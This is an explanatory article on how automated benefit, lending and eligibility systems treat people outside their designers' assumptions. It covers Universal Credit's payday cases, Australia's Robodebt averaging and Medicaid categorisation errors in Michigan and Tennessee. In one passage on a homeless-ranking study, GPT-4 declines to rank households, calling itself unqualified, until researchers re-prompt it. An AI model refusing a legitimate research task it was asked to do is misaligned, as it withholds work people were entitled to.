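# When people fall outside what an automated system's designers anticipated

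## How rules, learned scores and language models treat a case nobody planned for

Automated decision systems are computer programs that decide, or help an official decide, matters such as whether someone receives a benefit, whether a government accepts their immigration status, or whether a bank lends to them. The process is uneventful for most applicants because their circumstances match what the designers had in mind. For others, the software has no rule, no field for the relevant fact, or too few earlier examples of similar people. These people are unanticipated cases, and what happens to them depends a good deal on the kind of system.

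In an invented example, a grandmother has been raising her six-year-old grandson since his mother went into hospital, and no court has made an order about him. She applies for an allowance for people bringing up a child. The online form asks for her relationship to the boy but offers only "parent" and "legal guardian", and she is neither.

### Three kinds of system

A rule-based system checks each claim against tests that a programmer wrote in advance from the policy (is the child under 16, does the claimant live at the same address, is she a parent or legal guardian?). The claim succeeds if it passes all of them. If information is missing or no test fits the case, the software follows its default, which might be to refuse the claim or to pass it to a member of staff. The grandmother can leave the last question blank, in which case the default applies. She can tick "legal guardian", but the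 next page requires the date of a court order she doesn't have. Or she can tick "parent", which is false, and risk an accusation when the agency compares her claim with the birth register.

The two options may not match the law. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out that when a policy is too imprecise to turn directly into code, programmers may make their own judgement calls. For example, a statute might use the phrase "the person responsible for the child", which would cover the grandmother, and a programmer might have reduced it to two boxes.

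A learned system takes its scores or classifications from patterns in past data. Suppose the agency has 100,000 old claims, each marked correct or incorrect, and wants to score how likely a new claim is to be incorrect. Training software searches for the formula *f* with the smallest average error,

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is what the agency recorded about claim i, yᵢ is how that claim turned out, n is the number of claims and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If 50 of the 100,000 claims came from grandparents without a court order, a formula that got every one of them wrong would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The grandmother's score therefore comes largely from other people. If a different surname and a child's recent change of address went along with mistaken claims in the past, her score rises. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare the position of a highly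 skilled driver whose insurer charges more because other owners of red sports cars have more accidents. An agency can also train the software on officials' past decisions instead of on outcomes, and if those officials used to turn grandparents away, the software will learn to do the same.

A general-purpose model is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can read free text and apply a policy without being built for that one task. The grandmother can write three sentences about what happened. The model may connect what she wrote with the purpose of the allowance and recommend payment. It may instead apply only the two categories and refuse, or assume something she never wrote, such as a guardianship order. If the agency's other software accepts only "parent" or "legal guardian" from the model, her explanation is still lost at the next step.

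In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently language models rank homeless households by need. They had models compare households in St. Louis two at a time, using answers to real intake questionnaires, and built a ranking from the results. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, repeating the procedure with the same model and questionnaires produced agreement of between 0.03 and 0.48, depending on the model and the group of households. Unanswered questions were among the entries that most influenced the rankings, so missing information served as evidence about a household, though in no consistent direction. The researchers used small models that they could run on their own machines to protect the households' privacy. These models are far weaker than those an agency could buy at the end of 2026. In a companion test on ten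 published pairs of households, larger models mostly repeated their answer when given the same pair again, but their priorities shifted from one pair to the next.

One detail of that test is less dated than the rest. GPT-4 at first declined to choose between households, responding that it was not qualified, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it picked one. When software cannot handle a case, it can decline to decide (abstention) or pass the case to a person (handover), but an agency that insists on an answer every time gives up both options. Pressure to save money makes this more likely. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) warns, based on argument rather than measurement, that agencies adopting language models to save resources could overlook people who fall through gaps in policy.

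The systems also differ in how easily anyone notices a mistake. A silent failure is a wrong decision that gives neither the person affected nor the organisation any sign of a problem. When the form rejects the grandmother because it has no category for her, she at least knows what stopped her. A high risk score may only move her claim to a slower queue, and nobody tells her why. A language model can write a courteous letter saying that the allowance is for legal guardians, which both she and the agency may accept as final. It can also record her as a guardian and approve the claim, and she may learn of the mistake years later, when the agency demands repayment.

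### Four ways of falling outside the design

The grandmother's trouble begins because the form has no place to record her arrangement. A caseworker could hear about it and ask a question, but an online claimant can offer only evidence that fits an existing field. Learned systems have the same weakness. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes a computer science department that selects graduate students on their undergraduate subject and grades alone. The department may turn away a qualified applicant who studied something else and then spent years in relevant work, because its data don't distinguish that applicant from unqualified ones.

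Sometimes the fact reaches the record in the wrong category. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a home care assessment with a field for foot problems, where an assessor entered "none" because the person was an amputee. Software also makes this kind of error on its own. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) describes how YouTube's software classified videos by transgender people as sexually explicit and cut off their advertising income. When the creators removed the word "transgender" from a video's title and changed nothing else, the income came back.

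Past data may also hold too few similar people. If a medical condition appears once in a training set, getting it wrong barely raises the average error that a formula is trained to minimise. Collecting more data helps less than expected because people are unusual in their combinations of traits. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that a dataset ten or a hundred times larger might add only one more example of a rare combination. Cen and Raghavan caution that scarcity is not the whole explanation. A formula can also be too simple for the pattern it has to capture, or it can fail outside the place where it was trained, as they would expect of a tool built on American criminal cases and used in Britain.

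A rule can also defeat its own purpose when it is applied exactly as written. Suppose the agency did mean to pay only parents and legal guardians, so that the money would reach whoever looks after the child. The software correctly records that the grandmother is neither and refuses her, so a boy with no parent at home gets nothing.

These failures need different repairs. An extra option or a free-text box lets a form record a fact it had no place for. Somebody has to check a misclassified record against the actual person, and more examples may improve a learned score. None of these repairs helps when a rule gives the wrong result as written. Somebody then needs discretion, meaning the authority to depart from the usual outcome in a particular case. A language model may well work out that refusing the grandmother makes no sense, but she will still be refused unless the agency has allowed the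 model, or the official who reads its output, to act on that conclusion.

### Officials redraw the line before deciding

Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory compares algorithms with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called "street-level bureaucrats", the police officers, teachers, judges and others who apply policy to people directly. A decision boundary separates the cases that get one answer from those that get another. An official who meets a strange case can consider what the rule is for and redraw the boundary before deciding. An algorithm decides with its existing boundary, which changes only afterwards, if somebody reports the mistake and engineers retrain the system. By then it may have made hundreds of thousands of similar decisions.

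Their clearest example comes from Facebook. In 2008 mothers protested when the company took action against photographs of them breastfeeding, and it changed its nudity policy to allow such pictures. Its moderators then met unforeseen cases, such as pictures in which the baby was not feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was. They argued over what the exception was for and settled each point before ruling on it. The software that later detected nudity removed several of these kinds of picture based on its earlier training.

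Sending a case to a person whenever the software's confidence is low works for some cases, but a classifier can be highly confident about something that wasn't in its training data, such as a newly coined slur, and the case is then not referred.

Alkhatib and Bernstein said which advances would weaken their theory, which assumes that algorithms need feedback or retraining before they can update and will keep making confident mistakes about novel cases. Language models put the first assumption in doubt. Given the policy and the grandmother's account, a current model can reason about what the allowance is for before it answers, without retraining. This doesn't undermine the second assumption, because a model can reason at length and still give a wrong answer confidently. A model also starts afresh with each case unless the agency supplies a record of earlier decisions, whereas an official who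 has dealt with one such grandmother remembers her when the next one applies.

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, object that algorithms rarely work alone. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly whose rules were meant to cover everything. The rules could not cover breakdowns, so the maintenance workers who could repair the machines gained power that management could not control. By analogy, people in an automated office have discretion wherever the rules leave uncertainty, as does the clerk who tells the grandmother which box to tick.

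Discretion can also move towards a system's designers, as research on American landlords shows. For a 2026 study described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon interviewed 88 people involved in letting decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. Landlords who judged case by case could forgive an individual applicant. Those who used screening algorithms also made exceptions, but had to write them in advance for a whole category of people. Many ignored medical debt, which a family can incur through no fault of its own. They would not ignore past evictions, Ari Waldman explains in a review of the study for Jotwell, because excusing the innocent tenant meant excusing the worst one too. The benefit agency could likewise add "grandparent without a court order" to its form if its designers had heard of enough such families,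 but someone in a rarer situation would still have no exception because the designers would not have thought of one.

### A right to be an exception

An organisation can at present defend a harmful decision by showing that its tool is accurate across the whole population. Cen and Raghavan argue that where a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should instead presume that the tool does not suit the person being judged, and should inflict the harm only after taking due care to rule out that the person is an exception.

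Rules learned from data deserve particular attention, even though people generalise about each other too, partly because many organisations can use the same rule. A popular hiring tool can wrongly reject the same applicant for job after job, whereas one employer's mistake affects only one job. Similarly, if many welfare agencies use a tool that wrongly scores someone as a fraud risk, they all refuse that person. Later tools are then trained on the people the agencies accepted, so they repeat the mistake.

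The right involves three tests.

- **Harm.** The worse the possible consequence, the more the decision-maker must show on the other two tests. A trivial decision needs only a cursory look.
- **Individualisation.** How much of the relevant information about this particular person does the rule take into account?
- **Uncertainty.** How much doubt remains? Some doubt is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would reduce it. Some is aleatoric, meaning that nothing anyone could know at the time would remove it.

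Tailoring a prediction more closely to an individual can make it less certain. A medical tool that compares patients by their height and weight in every year of their lives, rather than only today, describes each patient more fully but has fewer comparable patients to learn from. Some doubt also always remains. Cen and Raghavan imagine confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder, which no amount of data about the baby could justify.

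Losing the allowance would seriously harm the grandmother, the record omits the fact her claim depends on, and the agency has few cases like hers. So the agency should not refuse her on the basis of a score, though it could still refuse her after investigating properly.

A person can claim the right without proving that the decision was mistaken. A defendant refused bail can never show that he would have turned up for trial, but he can show that the basis for the decision was too weak for what was at stake. If the judge had tossed a coin, the basis would be too weak even if the decision happened to be right. A careful decision can also turn out wrong without violating anyone's right. For disputes, Cen and Raghavan sketch a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. The claimant first shows that the decision fell short on one of the tests. The organisation may answer that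 doing better would take significant resources or disproportionately harm other people. The claimant may then propose a workable alternative.

The proposal relies on other legal frameworks to measure harm and does not specify how much certainty is enough for a given harm. It also concerns rules derived from data, so read literally it would not cover the grandmother's original problem, which was a written rule with two boxes. However, its main precedent does concern written rules. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence.

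### What fixed rules protect

Human discretion can also harm people. Alkhatib and Bernstein concede that officials have been agents of "immense prejudice and discrimination", and mention insurance guidelines that rated racially integrated neighbourhoods as inherently less safe than white ones. Discretion can be unfair even when officials mean well. Women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions, so an office that grants them on request will tend to favour men.

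Fixed rules guard against some of this. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that two people alike in every relevant respect should get the same answer, whichever day they apply and whoever handles the file. People can also plan around a rule they know. The grandmother could find out that she needs a court order and apply for one. But consistency alone doesn't help her much, because a system can consistently refuse every grandparent in her position.

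Mandatory minimum sentences in the United States show both the appeal of strict rules and their problems. Legislatures adopted them to make punishment fairer and more predictable. But as Cen and Raghavan recount, many juries refused to convict murderers who would automatically face execution, and prosecutors gained leverage because the choice of charge now largely fixed the sentence. Much of the judges' discretion passed to prosecutors, who exercised it out of public view.

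Some scholars would rather improve automated decisions than return them to officials. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) finds no general justification for such a right and argues instead for a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also cover due process, privacy and equality. In the statistical sense, a tool is calibrated if about one in ten of the people it gives a 10% risk turn out to be true cases. This standard is sensible, but it applies to groups, so a tool can meet it while misjudging the few grandparents in a group. Checking calibration within smaller subgroups helps only where each has enough members to measure. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. They add that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output,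 which weakens the case for solving the problem by putting an official at the end of the process.

### Recourse

Mistakes happen under every arrangement, so people need recourse, which means a way to learn of a decision, contest it and have it corrected. Their legal rights to recourse vary by country. Alkhatib and Bernstein recommend that someone independent of the person or system that made the original decision should hear appeals, and that organisations should explain people's rights in plain language and consider compensating lost income. They also suggest showing people the past cases that the software treated as most similar to theirs. The grandmother might see that it had grouped her with people claiming for children who lived elsewhere, and would then know what to dispute.

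Appeals can increase the total number of errors. An essay in Psyche gives a hypothetical example in which wealthy parents contest low grades that their children deserved, and fallible human reviewers wrongly raise them. The essay concludes that a review should also examine how the tool performs overall and whether it can be improved. If the agency grants the grandmother's appeal without changing its form, the next grandparent will have to appeal too.

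## Irregular wages: Universal Credit and Australia's Robodebt

The grandmother's claim failed because the form had no place for the fact that mattered. A benefit computer nearly always has a field for wages, but the right benefit amount also depends on which week or month the wages belong to. Britain's Universal Credit computer had the correct amount and date of every wage Danielle Johnson received, but she still got too little. Australia's Robodebt scheme often had only a person's income for the whole year. The scheme treated that income as if it had been earned evenly, and the government demanded repayment on that basis.

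### How a wage becomes an award

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it separately for each assessment period, a month counted from the date of the person's claim. For someone who claimed on 12 May, each period runs from the 12th of one month to the 11th of the next. The money arrives within seven days of the end of each period.

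Most employees don't have to report their wages. Each time an employer pays someone, it sends the details to the tax authority, HMRC, which passes them on to the Department for Work and Pensions. The computer adds up the wages reported during the assessment period and adjusts the award. According to the department's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), this happens without a separate decision about the person's earnings. If an employer reports nothing, the computer treats the earnings from that job as zero.

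The calculation starts from a maximum amount, which depends on the household's children, housing costs and other needs. Claimants who have children, or whose health limits their ability to work, also have a work allowance, which is the amount they can earn in each period before their benefit starts to fall. Above that, the award falls by a fixed share of every extra pound, called the taper. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the figures were a 63% taper and an allowance of £292 for a parent who received help with housing costs. For such a parent with no other income,

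award = maximum − 0.63 × (wages − £292).

There is no deduction if wages are below £292, and the award cannot fall below zero.

### Danielle Johnson's two paydays

Johnson was a single mother who worked as a dinner lady at a school. She earned £472 a month, and her maximum award was about £950. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month. She claimed on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next.

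This worked only when the last day of the month was a working day. In March 2018 the 31st was a Saturday and the 30th was Good Friday, so payday was Thursday 29 March. The assessment period from 28 February to 30 March therefore contained both the February and March wages, and the following period contained none. Of the twelve such periods that began between 31 December 2017 and 30 November 2018, only five contained exactly one payday.

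With the 2020 figures, the formula gives these results:

| Assessment periods | Wages counted | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | £472 | £113.40 | £836.60 |
| Another normal month | £472 | £113.40 | £836.60 |
| **Two normal months** | **£944** | **£226.80** | **£1,673.20** |
| Double-pay month | £944 | £410.76 | £539.24 |
| Month with no payday | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |
| **Double-pay month and nil month** | **£944** | **£410.76** | **£1,489.24** |

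Johnson earned the same £944 either way, but the shifted payday cost her about £184. She could use only one work allowance against the two wages in the double-pay month, and she had no wages to use the other against in the nil month. The loss is 63% of the unused £292 allowance, because Universal Credit fell by 63p for every pound she earned above her allowance.

*Fatally upsetting the computer*, Jed Meers's commentary on the case, gives a larger figure of £1,168 for the loss from four shifts in a year. This is four times the £292 allowance, which is the amount of earnings that lost protection. The benefit lost is 63% of that, or about £736. Johnson's evidence supports applying this 63% taper. She told the court that she was losing about £500 a year when, according to the judgment, the allowance was £192. With that allowance, four shifts come to £484 after the taper and £768 before it.

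The same accident could also make someone better off. If Johnson had earned £1,500 a month, she would have received about £378 in benefit over two normal months. A double-pay month would have reduced her award to zero, but no lower, and she would have received the full £950 the next month. The Department acknowledged that some higher-earning households might have gained in this way.

The rates have since changed. The work allowance for 2026/27 is £427 a month with housing costs and £710 without, according to the government's *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*, which it confirmed in February 2026. The taper is now 55%, according to PocketWise's *How Does a Pay Rise Affect Universal Credit?* An uncorrected shift would therefore cost a parent in Johnson's position about £235 today.

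The irregular awards caused harm beyond the yearly loss. Universal Credit is paid in arrears, so the small award came a month after the double wage, when the family had often already spent the money. Johnson went overdrawn and paid bank charges. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant who joined the case, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used a food bank. Claire Woods turned down a promotion because receiving two of the higher wages in one assessment period would have ended her award for that month. She later gave up her intended career in the health service, which paid on the last working day of the month, and took secretarial work at a livestock auction that would pay her in the first week.

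None of them could easily avoid the problem. Woods closed her claim to open another with better dates, but under the regulations, anyone who returned within six months kept their old dates. Barrett and another claimant, Katie Stewart, asked their employers for a different payday, but the employers would not run a separate payroll for a few people.

### What the regulation meant

Officials could already override the wage feed when its information was late or wrong, but that did not help Johnson, because her employer had reported every payment accurately and on time. She needed an exception for cases where correct data produced a senseless result.

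Regulation 54 requires the Department to calculate earned income "in respect of an assessment period" and to base it on "the actual amounts received in that period". In January 2019 two High Court judges held that this wording already required the Department to start with the amount received and adjust it where the money clearly belonged to another month, because "based on" did not mean "equal to".

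In June 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected this reading, with some reluctance. Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, pointed out that the regulation covers every kind of paid work, including that of a salesperson who gets a bonus for six months of sales or a builder who is paid at the start and end of a job. The High Court's reading left officials without guidance on which of these payments to move. It would also have required them to examine a great many claims individually, when Parliament had approved a system that a computer could run. The words "based on" had a simpler explanation, because other regulations require the Department to leave out certain items, such as some work expenses.

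The computer had applied the regulation correctly, but the court found that the minister had acted irrationally by failing to add an exception. To prove irrationality in English law, a claimant must show that no reasonable minister could have made the same choice, and judges are especially reluctant to reach that conclusion about welfare policy.

Several facts persuaded the judges. The government's own barrister accepted that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy. It was also predictable, since anyone can work out decades ahead which months will end on a weekend. It discouraged work, which Universal Credit was supposed to encourage. The regulations already had exceptions for other awkward situations, including a shortened assessment period for some people who won an appeal after starting a new claim. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants.

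Much of the argument was about the cost of changing the software. One official put it at £7.35 million or more, not counting savings lost through delay. Another said that a calculator able to move assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Correcting a claim by hand would take about an hour and a half. Divided among 85,000 people, £7.35 million is £86 each, less than half of what one shift cost Johnson, whereas £300 million would be about £3,500 each. Rose did not choose between the two estimates, but she could not accept that programmers were unable to make the computer recognise a payday that clashed with the end of an assessment period.

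Evidence about the system's design further weakened the Department's position. Nothing showed that anyone had explained the problem to the responsible minister. In 2012, officials had told the minister, who had been worried about people manipulating their pay, that they were working on thresholds that would prompt staff to investigate unusually large changes in earnings. The final scheme did not include these thresholds. If it had, a member of staff might have looked at Johnson's double wage and seen what had happened.

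### A correction that claimants had to ask for

The amended regulations took effect on 16 November 2020. They let the Department move a monthly wage into a different assessment period, so that normally only one wage from each employer counts in each period. The Department estimated that the problem affected fewer than 1% of working claimants.

The first version of the remedy was manual and would largely rely on claimants to report that they had received two wages in one period, according to the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020). Officials also planned to ask new claimants how often they were paid and to set alerts for people who had already complained. The committee, which advises the government on benefit rules, feared that many people would still miss out. It asked the Department to publish how many claimants needed a correction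 and what share of them got one, but the minister replied that he didn't have the data.

This meant that errors could go unnoticed. A claimant whose award dropped after two wage payments might reasonably assume that the computer was right, and if she didn't complain, the Department could not count her among those affected. Johnson's victory had given people like her a right to a correction, but many of them first had to realise that something was wrong.

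The amendment also did not help with earlier months. Between the judgment and the new rules, Claire Hall's *UC and 'double payment' of wages* advised claimants to ask the Department to reconsider and then to appeal, but warned that they would probably lose at first. Hall wrote for the Child Poverty Action Group, the charity whose solicitor represented three of the four women in Johnson's case.

One claimant who did appeal, identified only by her initials in the Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), was a hospital records assistant paid on the last Wednesday of each month. She claimed Universal Credit on 28 January 2020, and four times that year the Department counted two monthly wages in one assessment period and awarded her nothing. A lower tribunal sympathised but held that the old regulations still applied to those months.

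Judge Wright disagreed. The Court of Appeal had declared the calculation unlawful for people in this position, and its declaration went back at least as far as the decisions that Johnson and the others had challenged. All four nil awards were therefore unlawful. No lawful formula existed for that period, so the judge could not work out the correct amounts, and the minister had to decide the claims again without using the old formula. Wright also noted that the Department, which had always argued that the system could not manage such adjustments, had apparently overridden the computer by hand for Johnson herself for at least some months.

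### Why four-weekly pay was different

Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a paid carer for her grandmother, at the legal minimum of £8.21 an hour. Her trouble came from the benefit cap, a limit on the total that a household can receive in benefits. The cap does not apply to someone whose earnings in an assessment period reach 16 hours a week at the minimum rate, converted to a monthly figure. In her case the threshold was

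16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23.

One Universal Credit claimant worked exactly enough hours to be exempt from the benefit cap, but her employer paid her £525.44 every four weeks. In eleven of twelve monthly assessment periods, her pay was about £44 below the exemption threshold and she lost about £490 of benefit. In the twelfth she received two payments, so the cap did not apply.

A High Court judge ruled for her in July 2020, relying heavily on Johnson's case. He thought her case was stronger because her wages were perfectly regular and the problem arose almost every month. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021) and called the similarity between the cases "superficial".

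Johnson was paid monthly, as Universal Credit's designers expected most people to be, but a bank holiday had pushed one wage into the wrong period. Moving it back restored the pattern the scheme assumed. Pantellerisco's pay cycle did not match the monthly period. To help her, the Department would have had to count money she had earned but not yet received, or return to a test based on hours worked, which ministers had deliberately abandoned. An official gave evidence that either change would have to handle fluctuating pay and people with several jobs. The High Court judge had noted that employers already tell HMRC how often they pay each worker. Lord Justice Underhill answered that knowing the pay cycle does not settle how to treat wages the worker has not yet received.

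The claimant's lawyers had not proposed a detailed solution, and Parliament had approved the regulations. Underhill hoped the Department would find a remedy, but he did not think a court could call the lack of one irrational.

The distinction makes sense as a limit on what judges should redesign, but it has little to do with how badly the system treated each woman. Pantellerisco was losing roughly £5,400 a year, about seven times the £736 that four shifts would have cost Johnson at 2020 rates. Pantellerisco lost her case because the court asked how far a remedy would disturb the scheme, and her case exposed a deeper mismatch. She eventually solved the problem by finding an employer who paid monthly.

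### Robodebt's missing fortnights

Australian benefit recipients report their income every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The tax office also records what employers paid each person. From 2015 the government compared the two sets of records, a process called data matching, to look for people whose tax records showed more income than they had reported.

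A difference between the records is a sensible reason to ask a question, but Robodebt left recipients to explain the difference, and they might need payslips from several years earlier. If a person did not reply or could not supply enough detail, the system divided the income on the tax record evenly across the fortnights it covered, treated the result as the person's actual earnings, and calculated a debt.

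A hypothetical warehouse worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then lost the job. He claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reported no income. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight of his claim.

Suppose, again using invented rates, that the benefit was A$600 a fortnight, that he could earn A$100 without losing any of it, and that it then fell by 50 cents for each extra dollar. On an income of A$1,000 he would have been entitled to only A$150. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills him A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

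The A$26,000 total and the division were correct. The mistake was to use a yearly average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The average is a reasonable guess for people with a steady wage all year, but they are less likely to need unemployment benefit. Claimants have often lost a job, started one or worked irregular shifts, so the method was likely to fail for them.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Lucinda Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice faced demands over a debt of more than A$14,000. Some people went hungry, and the Australian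 broadcaster SBS also linked the scheme to deaths by suicide.

Deanna Amato won the decisive legal case in November 2019, after the government had taken her tax refund to pay an alleged debt. The government conceded before trial, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the debt was not validly based, because a decision-maker could not conclude from an average that she had been overpaid in any particular fortnight. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month, and in 2020 it agreed to refund the money.

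A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The software had done what officials wanted, but the inquiry found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the first letters went out, that averaging might not fit the legislation. It also found that the proposal later put to Cabinet did not mention the need to change the law. Holmes recommended reforming the law on automated government decisions.

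### Compensation, years later

The 2021 settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the agency distributed about A$112 million under that settlement in 2022, and the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed in September 2024. The government then agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

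The deal costs A$548.5 million in total. Besides A$475 million in compensation, which comes on top of the refunds, it includes up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*.

Justice Beach approved the Robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) lists "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence" among the subjects of his judgment. Gordon Legal expected to begin payments before the end of 2026. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income testing* explains that the government has exempted the payments from debt recovery and from the income tests for benefits, and plans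 to exempt them from income tax.

The government had identified supposed debtors automatically, but they had to register to be compensated. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to compensation. About 125,000 people registered, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The government had claimed money from more than three times as many people, although that group may not exactly match those eligible for the new payment.

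### A literal rule and a guess treated as fact

More accurate data would not have helped Johnson. An auditor could have compared her record with her payslips and found no mistake. Only somebody who asked what the work allowance was for would have seen the problem. But more accurate data would have protected the warehouse worker. The rule in his case, that benefits depend on fortnightly income, was reasonable, and a single payslip showing when his job ended would have exposed the error.

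Averaging did a lot of damage in Australia, but it would have helped Johnson. The average of £944 and nothing is £472, which was her real monthly wage, and the Welfare Reform Act 2012 allowed ministers to calculate earnings that way. They chose to use actual receipts because these were simple to automate and reflected the cash coming into a household. Neither method is safe in every case. Averaging would have corrected Johnson's record because her earnings only appeared to change, due to the calendar. The warehouse worker's income really did stop, and averaging hid the reason he had claimed.

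Robodebt also gives some support to the British officials who resisted counting assumed earnings in Pantellerisco's case. But her hours and hourly pay were known and steady, so an official could have checked any estimate against them. The harm from a wrong estimate also depends on how an agency uses it. If an agency uses an average to choose which records to check, a wrong guess leads to a phone call or a search for a payslip. Robodebt used averages to establish debts and left people to disprove them.

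## Medicaid: overlooked disabilities and home-care hours set by formula

Universal Credit and Robodebt made errors about when people had earned their money. Eligibility for Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, also depends on which of many groups a person belongs to. The federal government and the states fund it together, each state runs its own version, and it covers about 67 million people.

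To qualify for Medicaid, a person must fit at least one category, such as child, pregnant woman or disabled adult, and must usually have an income below that category's limit. Tennessee has dozens of categories. They differ in how much income they allow and which income they count, so someone can be over the limit in one category and well under it in another. A refusal is therefore correct only if the person doesn't qualify under any category.

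### Marie Noon's earnings

Marie Noon managed a bank in Michigan before she developed adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory arthritis that kept her out of work for eight years. She later returned to work, lost her private insurance, and in August 2025 applied for Freedom to Work, a Medicaid programme for disabled adults with jobs. The state refused her in September. Its notice used incorrect income information and said she was not disabled, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*.

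Michigan decides such claims with a computer system called Bridges, which the consulting firm Deloitte has operated since 2006. Medicaid is supposed to count only half of some disabled people's earnings. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova of Disability Rights Michigan, believes that Bridges counted all of Noon's earnings because it did not identify her as disabled, although the state already had the information needed to do so.

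Suppose the income limit is $2,000 a month and a disabled woman earns $3,000 (both figures are invented).

| | Disability registered | Disability not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Earnings counted | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Result | Qualifies | Refused |

With these figures, a disability missing from the record changes the result for anyone earning between $2,000 and $4,000. A disabled woman who earns $1,200 passes the income test either way, so nobody would notice from the result that her record was wrong.

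A claimant who receives such a refusal may not notice the mistake either. The letter says she earns too much, and she has little reason to doubt it unless she knows about the half-earnings rule. Noon questioned her refusal, but the state workers she called didn't know about Freedom to Work. She spent months appealing while paying hundreds of dollars for her medicines, and her doctor agreed to see her less often to keep the bills down. Michigan approved her in January 2026.

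Kolosova's explanation fits the notice, but neither Deloitte nor the state would answer detailed questions about the case. Her organisation now gets two or three calls a month about Freedom to Work refusals. This suggests that the state has wrongly refused other people besides Noon, though it doesn't show how many.

### An approval that works like a refusal

Other disabled people in Michigan were approved for the wrong programme, Plan First, a limited form of Medicaid that pays for birth control, treatment of sexually transmitted infections and little else. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers told a senior state official that people who had long received full Medicaid because of a disability were "being automatically enrolled in Plan First". They lost access to services they depended on.

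This kind of mistake is hard to find in an agency's statistics, because the person still counts as enrolled. In a similar case in 2023, Texas placed Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome who was recovering from jaw surgery, in a programme for family planning and cancer screening. The state admits the error but maintains that her full cover never lapsed, which her lawyer disputes.

Since January 2025, Bridges has had to evaluate every other kind of coverage before it can approve Plan First. Michigan asked Deloitte for the change but says its purpose was "not to correct system errors". The state had denied any problem with Plan First until reporters produced the lobbyist's email. It still says it knows of no widespread fault affecting disability categories, and Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities".

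In Michigan, enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over roughly four years. Advocates found this suspicious because people seldom leave that category except by dying or recovering. The state attributes the fall to renewals after the pandemic, changes in people's circumstances and moves to other categories. The fall is consistent with both the state's explanation and the advocates' suspicion, because a person wrongly moved to Plan First also counts as a move to another category.

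The new order of tests did not prevent Noon's refusal eight months later. Software can check every category in the right order and still refuse a disabled person if her record lists her as not disabled.

### Tennessee's missing markers

Tennessee's lawyers tried to use this distinction as a defence. The Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee* explains that thirty-five children and adults had brought a class action over losing their cover under TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme. In 2019 TennCare had introduced TEDS, a system built by Deloitte. The plaintiffs alleged that TEDS did not reliably test for several disability categories before ending people's cover.

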